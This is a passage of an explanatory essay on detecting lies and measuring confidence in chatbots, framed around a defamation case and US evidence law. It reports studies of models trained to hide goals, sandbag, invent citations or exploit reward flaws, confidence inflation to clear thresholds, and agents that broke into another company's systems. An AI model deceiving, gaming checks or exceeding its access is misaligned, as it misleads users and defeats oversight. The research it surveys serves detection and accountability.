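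Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on seven of the same models. Half of the 163,016 conversations in their training set contained a knowing falsehood, which a reader could usually identify from the text. Many ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The model's "Yes" and "No" were each sometimes true and sometimes false, so the probe could not rely on either word. Their most powerful probe read six layers and every token in the last exchange, while Cooney and colleagues' best probe read one layer at the word "yes" or "no".

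Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained their own model to promote Bird Labs, an invented company that rents out computing power. When its hidden instructions identified the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips toward Bird Labs and denied having any such goal. Another model without that goal truthfully gave the same denial. They removed the models' written reasoning so a reader could not tell the lie from the honest denial. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

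They then changed only the line describing the customer in the hidden instructions. With a free user, the model didn't promote Bird Labs, so its denial was arguably sincere. The probe flagged 2% of these denials, compared with 94% of those made to business customers, so it was probably not reacting to the words of the denial or to some general trace of the extra training. It may still have been detecting the active goal rather than the lie, since the two always occurred together in this experiment.

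The results for all eight models were more mixed. The thresholds in the table allow at most 2% false alarms. The last column uses the model's own probabilities of answering "Yes" or "No" to "Did you respond truthfully?" instead of the probe.

| What the model hides | Probe's AUROC | Lies the probe caught | Lies caught by asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
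| Protecting animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering AI researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assuming a male user | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Assuming a female user | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Failing at mathematics on purpose | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The 94% was therefore the best result of the eight, and for a typical model the probe missed more than half the lies. It still improved on earlier work. In a separate comparison on the seven shared models, with the models' reasoning visible, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, while Cooney and colleagues' best probe had reached 0.75. Much of the gain seems to have come from the probe's design.

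The model that invents citations is the closest to the accountant's chatbot. When asked whether it invents sources, this model gave false denials, and the probe caught 37% of them. The researchers tested the probe on those denials, not on the invented citations. A comparable test for the accountant would ask the chatbot whether it makes up criminal convictions and use the probe on its answer. That might show that the chatbot lies about its habits without showing that it lied about her.

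Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model that fails at mathematics may not always believe it has a hidden goal. When they first gave it a mathematics problem and let it answer wrongly, the AUROC for its later denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues had found clear signs of the goal in this kind of model while it was working on mathematics problems. The two findings are consistent if the model's belief depends on the context. However, researchers could misuse this explanation to excuse any missed lie by deciding afterwards that the model had been sincere. The mathematics experiment helps guard against this because it tests the explanation on new conversations.

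A different experiment used beliefs that models already had. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten runs, then added a hint that pointed to another answer. When the model changed its answer, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. For all but the smallest models, the probe identified false replies well. The chatbot's answers about the accountant would not have met the ten-out-of-ten standard, so this result doesn't extend to a case like hers.

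### Asking the model whether it lied

As the table shows, asking the model whether it had been truthful caught about as many lies as the probe did. This can work even if the model never admits lying, because it may answer "Yes, I was truthful" every time but give that answer a slightly lower probability when it has lied. To use this difference, an investigator needs the token probabilities and a set of known lies and honest answers for comparison.

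Relying on what a model says about itself is riskier. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B. It answered that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not supposed to disclose to users, although nobody is known to have given it either. They also asked about four habits, such as inventing citations, that other researchers had trained into modified versions. The ordinary model falsely reported having these habits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%, so the rate of false reports varies considerably between models.

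The researchers put the 22 questions to a version of Llama trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. It admitted to having a hidden objective but denied that it had learned to exploit those flaws. It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. An investigator who believed it would have learned that something was wrong but looked for the wrong problem.

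To be good evidence, a model's report about itself should depend on the state it describes. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by training models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. A Llama model predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. The Llama model therefore seems to have used information about itself that the examples did not contain.

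*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. One model may predict itself better without any introspection, simply because two models differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. A further experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. When they changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions about itself changed to match. But the ability was limited. After training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, up from 32.6%, and models did poorly at predicting features of long outputs such as stories.

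Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested models' reports about their internal states by changing those states. Researchers added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) says they almost never reported a thought when the researchers had added nothing. It also describes later work in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. Anthropic warns that even when a model names the concept correctly, it may make up the rest of its description.

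In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Claude's answer. When they asked about it, Claude said it had been an accident. They then added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before that answer, and Claude accepted the word as intentional. This is evidence that the model used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say something. It also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention that someone else planted. If the accountant's chatbot said that it had meant to write "convicted", we could infer only that the word fitted its earlier activations, since it might have meant to write the word without having any idea whether she was guilty.

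Training might make such reports more reliable. Cooney and colleagues suggest rewarding models for admitting that they lied. OpenAI has trained a model to add a confession after its answer, and rewards the confession for honesty regardless of the answer's quality. This reduces the incentive to hide a fault, but someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. That is much easier when the model broke an explicit instruction than when the dispute is about what it believed. A model also can't confess to an honest error that it hasn't recognised. For the accountant, the most useful confession would be that the chatbot had no source for the conviction, which it could admit without having lied.

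### What a chatbot can know about its maker

Starbuck's case relies on a chatbot's alleged statement that Google deliberately engineered it to be biased. No matter how well a model can introspect, it could learn its maker's reasons only from its training text or prompt. Binder and colleagues make a similar point about the sentence "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". The sentence is true when GPT-4o says it, but it isn't evidence of introspection, because the model probably learned it from its training data or prompt.

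Training can also enable a model to describe its own habits accurately. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* describes earlier research in which models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure. But a habit alone does not show whether the model's developer intended it. Cooney and colleagues deliberately trained a model to invent citations, while other models invent them because of ordinary flaws in training, and both kinds might truthfully say "I make up sources".

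A model's report of its own bias could still be a useful lead. If the Bird Labs model reported that it favoured one company, an investigator could ask it the same questions while posing as a business customer and then as a free user, and compare the recommendations. The comparison would confirm the bias, and the researchers' training instructions would show that it was deliberate.

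## Would the measures stay accurate once something depended on them?

The developers of the models in these experiments had little to gain or lose from the results. That would change if courts began to excuse a false statement whenever the model's confidence was above, say, 90%. A company could then protect itself by making its model more reliable or, far more cheaply, by making it report confidence above that threshold more often. If it did the second, the reported confidence would stop tracking accuracy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

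The developer has the most power over the measures because it can change the model itself. Miao and Ungar's steering raised a model's stated confidence without giving it any new information, and a developer could do much the same through training.

A deployer that buys the model still chooses the test questions, the prompt and the marking rule, and it can choose which answers users see. Suppose it generates ten answers about the accountant and shows the one with the highest stated confidence. If four of them are accusations with a stated confidence of 95% and the other six have lower stated confidence, every client will see an accusation.

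An expert witness can't change the model but can choose among measurements of it. If an expert tries 20 worthless probes, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking accurate in a small test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The accountant's expert and the company's expert can each do this to support opposite conclusions.

### Scores that reward honest reporting

A model can pass a calibration test by giving every answer the same confidence, as long as that confidence matches its overall accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Its Brier score is 0.16. A model that reports 98% on half its answers and 62% on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates, is equally well calibrated but has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of about 0.128. *Evaluating large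 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the more extreme example of a model that has no calibration error because it answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $r$, the expected penalty is

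$$(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r=p$.

The second term disappears when the model is certain to be wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their question sets (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

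Adding one point for each right answer can repair this. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is never less than the zero for a deliberate error. But if the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative, and so worse than a deliberate error, whenever $p$ is below 50%. Tan and colleagues saw the effect on one set of questions about texts with some passages removed.

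| Reward during training | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on the hard questions, which suggests that it was giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That would be a good reply about the accountant, but a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence would earn the same reward.

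Even among proper scoring rules, a developer can choose one that suits it. Some penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence. The choice matters only because real models learn imperfectly and don't report their exact chance of being right. Tan and colleagues found that these rules tended to leave models more overconfident than other proper rules did. A developer could use one and still truthfully say that it had trained its model with a proper scoring rule.

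Proper scoring rules also stop rewarding honesty when something besides the score depends on the report. Suppose the deployer shows only answers reported with at least 80% confidence, and training rewards the model for each answer shown. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) works out when exaggerating confidence increases the model's total reward under such an arrangement. Reporting 80% instead of an honest 62% adds $(0.80-0.62)^2=0.0324$ to the expected Brier penalty. If the reward for having the answer shown is larger than that, the model does better overall by exaggerating. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reporting 80% adds 0.25 to the expected penalty, so the reward for being shown would have to exceed 0.25.

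Training can favour the inflated report by favouring whatever gets more reward, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. With a sharp cutoff, however, training that makes only small changes may never produce the inflated report, because a report of 65% is penalised slightly more than an honest 62% and still doesn't get the answer shown. Lovén and colleagues also ran experiments that generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. They found the predicted inflation in all three families of open models they tested.

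If a legal rule excused statements above 90% confidence, an inspector could look for exaggeration by checking whether reports cluster exactly at that cutoff. Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. The number of answers the inspector must check grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting an inflation of 5 percentage points takes about four times as many answers as detecting one of 10.

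### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Developers already train models to do well on tests that discourage expressing doubt, since most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose keeping one point for a right answer but subtracting a penalty $L$ for each error, and stating the penalty in the question. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. The table gives the results for a model that is 30% confident.

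| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score of a guess at 30% | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | 0 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer containing factual errors. This can have a large effect on rankings. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined most of the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

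A company may therefore have to accept a lower accuracy score to reduce false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a precaution in which a model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two don't agree. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but with one point deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. If each of the chatbot's answers independently had a 40% chance of accusing the accountant, both would do so only 16% of the time, so the precaution would block most of the accusations.

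### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues also stated the scoring rule in the prompt for four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions when the penalty for errors was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Later experiments suggest that a model may decline more often without weighing its confidence. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold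 even when the prompt told them how likely their answer was to be right. A deployer could therefore report a high rate of abstention and make its chatbot look cautious by adding one line to the prompt.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models' abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. Applying a cutoff to their stated confidence afterwards gave better results, which suggests that the models had some useful information about their own accuracy but did not use it when deciding whether to abstain.

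Several groups have tried to train the behaviour directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used a separate model for each penalty. Earlier attempts to train one model to follow any threshold had failed, and He, He and colleagues found a likely reason in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). In a common training method, a model answers the same question several times, and the developer subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 1 and −9, but after the division both pairs become 1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training.

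He and colleagues left out the division and limited the largest penalties. When they raised the target accuracy from 10% to 90%, their model declined 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 68% to 81%. This is clear progress, but a company would still be exaggerating if it told a court that its chatbot answered only when it was 90% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also points out that a penalty gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

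### The incentive not to know

A company that ignores a low truth-probe score is harder to excuse than a company with no probe, so companies have a reason not to install one. How strong that reason is depends on the liability rule.

| Liability rule | Never measures confidence | Measures it but ignores low scores | Measures it and blocks low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual malice | Usually protected | Exposed if the people responsible saw the score | Usually protected |
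| Negligence | Exposed if a reasonable company would have measured | Exposed if the scores were reliable | Better protected |
| Liability without fault | Pays for every harmful falsehood | Pays for every harmful falsehood | Pays for fewer falsehoods |

Under actual malice, a company that measures confidence and blocks low-scoring statements gets about the same legal protection as one that never measures it. The company that measures also has to pay for the system, and its logs may help a plaintiff if a low-scoring statement gets through. Under the other two rules, a company can reduce its liability by measuring if the measure works. Customers who want accurate answers also give companies a reason to measure, regardless of the law.

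The law doesn't reward people for keeping themselves ignorant, but a company's decision never to install a probe looks more like a failure to investigate, which is not enough for actual malice. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the Ohio newspaper's purposeful avoidance of the truth as grounds for liability, and Lord Herschell would have denied the defence of honest belief to anyone who shut his eyes to the facts. But the newspaper had a particular accusation in front of it, along with denials and a tape that it chose not to play. The company avoids information about millions of future statements, none of which it has in mind.

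The reply becomes much stronger once the accountant has written to the company. If the company has a reliable way to check statements about her and refuses to use it, the comparison with the tape is close. Her case would also be stronger if emails showed that managers dropped the probe because they feared what it would find, although she would still have to connect that fear to this accusation. The company's best answer would be that the probe didn't work, since declining to use a detector that misses half of all false statements is not obviously an attempt to avoid the truth.

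Duties to keep records solve only part of the problem. In US litigation, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve any relevant confidence logs it already has, but it doesn't have to start keeping them. The duty may even make logging less attractive.

A legislature could go further and require companies to measure confidence and keep the results. Companies could then no longer benefit from failing to measure it, but they would have more reason to train their models to register less doubt. A developer that must record a model's confidence would prefer a high figure, and could get one by using a scoring rule that tolerates overconfidence. Training against a lie detector carries a similar risk. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that it can produce either honesty or a model that merely satisfies the detector.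 The law would therefore also need to require companies to compare the recorded confidence regularly with the facts.

### Sealed tests, outside testers and several measures

A sealed test, whose questions the developer never sees, prevents training on the answers, as in the private test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. But it becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the developer learns something from each score. A developer that submits 20 versions of a model and releases the best scorer benefits from the same luck as the expert with 20 probes. The tester would need to limit attempts or replace the questions. For the accountant's purposes, the questions would also have to be about private people, since accuracy on geography would reveal little about accuracy on accusations of fraud.

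Outside testers keep the deployer from controlling the questions, the prompt and the marking rule, but the developer can still train the model toward any method it expects them to use. A tester that the company hires and can replace also has a reason to avoid harsh results, so it would be better if a regulator or an insurer chose the tester.

Using several measures helps if a trick that improves one makes another worse. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions that measures both how well models recall facts and how well they recognise gaps in their knowledge. Its overall index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also publishes a separate hallucination rate. In its *All evaluations*, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was the very small MiniCPM5-1B.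 The most likely explanation is that it declined most of the many questions it couldn't answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which excludes models that mostly refuse.

The measures also need to be independent of each other, but stated confidence, token probability and probe scores all depend on the same weights, so training aimed at one can change the others. A tester could keep one measure secret and compare it with those the developer knows about. If a new version of the chatbot states much higher confidence but its ten runs agree no more often than before, the developer may have trained it to sound sure. This would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove it, since the accountant's chatbot could have stated 95% confidence when 4 of 10 runs agreed without anyone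 gaming the measures.

To find out whether the higher confidence was justified, the tester would have to compare a fresh sample of the chatbot's statements about private people with court records, which a developer can't change by training its model.

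## Would a court accept such a measurement, and what would it prove?

Suppose the accountant sues the company, and her expert wants to tell the jury that the truth probe gave the accusation a score of 0.30. A US judge would first have to decide whether the jury may hear this. Even if the judge allows it, the jury could still find that the score proves very little.

### From Frye to Rule 702

The oldest American test for scientific evidence comes from a case about lie detection. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify that his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The trial judge refused to allow the testimony, and the appeals court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923). It held that a method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field, and physiologists and psychologists had not accepted this one. New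 York, Illinois and some other states still use versions of this test.

The U.S. Supreme Court replaced the general-acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges now have to assess reliability themselves. The Court suggested asking whether scientists can test the method and have done so, whether it has been through peer review, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The evidence must also fit the question in dispute. For example, the Court said that the phase of the moon can help show whether a night was dark, but it can't help show whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night unless there is further proof of a link.

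Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

### Applying Daubert to the 0.30

The accountant's expert could offer the probe score for the statement about her. If the company had tested its chatbot on about 1,000 statements about private people, the expert could instead offer the percentage of statements with similar scores that were true, which we'll suppose is 15%. A court would treat these two kinds of evidence quite differently under *Daubert*.

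| Question from *Daubert* | Truth-probe score of 0.30 | Estimate of 15% from checked statements |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes, if they can get the activations | Yes, by checking more statements against court records |
| Peer review? | Of similar probes, but not of this one | Of the general method, but not of the company's test |
| Known error rate? | For subjects such as cities, but not for private people's records | Yes, for statements like those the company checked |
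| Standards for its use? | None for choosing the layer, training statements or threshold | None for choosing the comparison group |
| General acceptance? | Not as a measure of belief | As a way of estimating accuracy |
| Fit? | Only where the model's internal state matters | Better for carelessness than for belief |

Other researchers can test the probe, which is its best feature. Published code, for instance, let Cooney and colleagues find the threshold mistake in an earlier probe. But a court that had heard a case before the correction would have relied on an inflated detection rate.

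The lack of standards is harder to excuse. There is no agreed procedure for choosing between probes that contradict each other, as Jayabahu's two did, so a judge would have good grounds to exclude both. A judge applying *Daubert* carefully would be unlikely to admit the 0.30 today as proof of what the chatbot believed.

Fit may be the larger obstacle in a defamation case. Actual malice depends on the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication, so the score would be relevant only if one of them had seen it. Even then, the accountant would need evidence that the probe was reliable, because ignoring a meaningless score isn't reckless.

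### The polygraph and the brain scan

Courts have spent a century deciding whether to trust lie detectors. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), a polygraph test had indicated no deception when an airman, Edward Scheffer, denied using drugs. His urine test then came back positive for methamphetamine. A military rule of evidence banned all polygraph results, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban because experts did not agree that polygraphs were reliable. Estimates of their accuracy ranged from about 87% down to little better than a coin toss. Published results for lie-detecting probes vary even more, from perfect ranking to far worse than guessing, so this reason for exclusion applies to them too.

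Four of the justices also worried that jurors would defer to the polygraph instead of judging for themselves whether a witness was honest. Jurors have long experience of judging people but almost none of judging a chatbot's activations, so a probe would replace less of their own judgment than a polygraph would. But they would also be less able to notice when the probe's score was absurd.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Academies review, found that among people untrained in beating the test, polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The median AUROC in the laboratory studies was 0.86. The best probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had a median AUROC of 0.91 across eight models, only slightly better than the polygraph, which American courts usually keep from juries. The review also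 warned that people might learn to defeat the polygraph. Probes raise the same concern, because a developer has far more control over a model's activations than a suspect has over his pulse.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Semrau* (2012), which concerned good faith. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of defrauding Medicare and other health programmes, offered brain scans that supposedly showed he had not meant to cheat, and a federal appeal court upheld their exclusion. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, where researchers had told volunteers to lie about things that hardly mattered to them. Semrau was also older than the volunteers in the main studies. Both criticisms apply almost equally to lie-detecting probes, because researchers often train them on models that they have told to lie and test them on topics unlike an obscure accountant's record.

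Semrau's expert had also scanned him again after one scan indicated deception, and the repeat came out in his favour. An expert who tries probes until one gives a helpful score is doing much the same thing. Another of the court's reasons was that the expert could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, not whether he had been truthful on any particular question. That reason does not apply to a probe, because it scores individual sentences. The scans also took place years after the billing, by which time Semrau's memories and beliefs could have changed, a problem that an unaltered copy of a model does not have.

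### When no expert testifies

The investigator, who knows little about language models, might want to tell the jury that he asked the chatbot how sure it was and it answered "95%". Rule 702 may not stop him, because it governs expert witnesses. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a more alarming example in an article abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

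Proposed Federal Rule 707, which is not in force, would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal committee on evidence rules voted 8–1 to publish a draft in May 2025, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and that public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Critics feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data, or that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants.

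The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule and rewrote it for further study. The new draft, set out in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

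The draft is still a useful guide to what judges may ask. Under its explanatory note, they should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable, though an expert could overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate. Such a study, if it covered statements about private people, would help the accountant more than a theory of what the probe detects.

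Bellin would instead treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman's committee thought hearsay law a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the hearsay rules already have a well-developed way to sort statements that juries may hear from those they may not. One of those rules allows a party's own statements to be used against it, so his approach would again raise the question of whether a chatbot speaks for its company. Starbuck could rely on a chatbot's alleged admissions when Google moved to dismiss his case, but at trial he would have to show that the rules of evidence allow them.

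The accusation raises none of these difficulties, because the accountant offers "A court convicted her of fraud in 2019" to prove that the chatbot wrote it, not that it is true. But the "95%" matters only if it accurately measures something.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a judge admits a lie detector that catches 94% of knowing falsehoods and wrongly flags 3% of other statements, the rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained for their Bird Labs model. If the detector flags the chatbot's accusation, a juror would need to know how common knowing falsehoods are among the statements being tested before concluding that the chatbot almost certainly lied.

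If 1 statement in 200 is a knowing falsehood, then 20,000 statements include 100 of them. The detector catches 94. It also flags 3% of the other 19,900, which is 597. Only 94 of its 691 alarms are right, or about 14%. If 30 statements in 100 are knowing falsehoods, it catches 5,640 of 6,000 and wrongly flags 420 of 14,000, so about 93% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of statements are knowing falsehoods, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest,

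$$\Pr(\text{knowing falsehood}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The National Academies made the same point about screening for spies. In their example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and a polygraph set to catch 8 of them also flags about 1,600 loyal employees.

A company might want to defend itself by pointing out that the detector flagged nothing. Across eight models, the same probe caught a median of 40% of lies. The table compares the Bird Labs result with that median, using an assumed false alarm rate of 2%.

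| Detector | Share of knowing falsehoods | Chance of one after an alarm | Chance of one after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 94%, wrongly flags 3% | 1 in 200 | 14% | 0.03% |
| Catches 94%, wrongly flags 3% | 30 in 100 | 93% | 2.6% |
| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 2% | 1 in 200 | 9% | 0.3% |
| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 2% | 30 in 100 | 90% | 21% |

When the typical detector flags nothing, a 30% suspicion falls only to 21%. That is a weak defence, and the company would do better to rely on other evidence.

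Even an alarm that is right only 14% of the time when it goes off is relevant, because it raises the probability of a knowing falsehood from 0.5% to 14%. But the alarm alone would not win an ordinary civil case, where the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and actual malice requires even clearer proof.

The accountant's case also needs different numbers. Since nobody disputes that the accusation is false, the jury would have to decide whether it was a knowing falsehood or an honest error. The relevant figure is therefore the share of false accusations against little-known people that are knowing falsehoods, which no one has measured. The 3% false-alarm rate doesn't apply here either, because it was measured on true denials, and a detector might flag honest errors much more often. If 5% of such accusations were knowing falsehoods, an alarm would be right 62%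 of the time if the detector flagged 3% of honest errors, but only 20% of the time if it flagged 20% of them.

Laboratory error rates may not apply in court for another reason. Researchers trained the Bird Labs model to hide one particular goal, and they knew when it was lying. A disputed statement from a commercial chatbot comes from a different model, concerns a different subject, and has no known answer to check the measurement against.

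### Running the model again

An investigator can estimate the rate of accusations much more precisely by rerunning a stored model thousands of times. With 4 accusations against her in 10 runs, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 12% to 74%. With 400 in 1,000 runs, it would narrow to about 37% to 43%.

The investigator can probe the model without getting it to repeat the accusation. He can feed the original conversation and answer back through the same model and record its activations. The words are already fixed, so the model does no sampling, and small numerical differences between machines should matter little.

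However, he needs exactly the same model, and companies often update or withdraw their models. A later version might never accuse her, but that would show nothing about the version that did. He also needs the full prompt, including any web pages the model retrieved, and the sampling settings to reproduce the ten runs.

The accountant may doubt that the company has handed over the right model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A company commits to a particular model in advance, then produces a cryptographic proof that this model generated a given response. Users currently have no way to check which model did. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs carry an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Such a proof would establish which model wrote the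 accusation, but not what the model believed.

### What an outside examiner would need

Even with the right model and the full conversation, an examiner needs access to the activations, examples of known lies to train a detector on, and enough computing power to run everything. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each contributes. In one experiment, published in November, they trained lie detectors on four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models had either told the truth or followed an instruction to deceive.

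The researchers first gave the detector the text of the reply, then added token probabilities, and then added activations one layer at a time. They also varied the number of example conversations, from 100 to 3,000, and the size of the detector.

| What the examiner has | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, activations from one layer | 0.92 |
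| 3,000 conversations, activations from one layer | 0.98 |

Access to the layer closest to the output helped most, adding 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 conversations. A court could therefore order a company to disclose one layer's activations instead of all of them, which might ease the company's concern about trade secrets. This would not suit every model, since Mistral's results kept improving with deeper layers.

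These results cover only the kind of lie that the detectors were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 for that kind and 0.67 for new ones. When models lied by giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the detectors for Llama and Mistral performed close to chance. More training data often made the detectors slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because they became too specialised. An examiner could therefore have all the access and data he asked for and still be unable to assess an accusation unlike any of his examples.

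Access also matters for catching a company that supplies false records. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers could do no better than guess. Seeing more of the model's internal values helped, although the experiment used small classifiers, not language models.

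Outside investigators often get much less access than this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was done by three researchers in six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A plaintiff has an advantage because a court can order a company to produce evidence, but she would have to persuade the judge that the access was worth its cost.

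Even developers, who have the best access, remain cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

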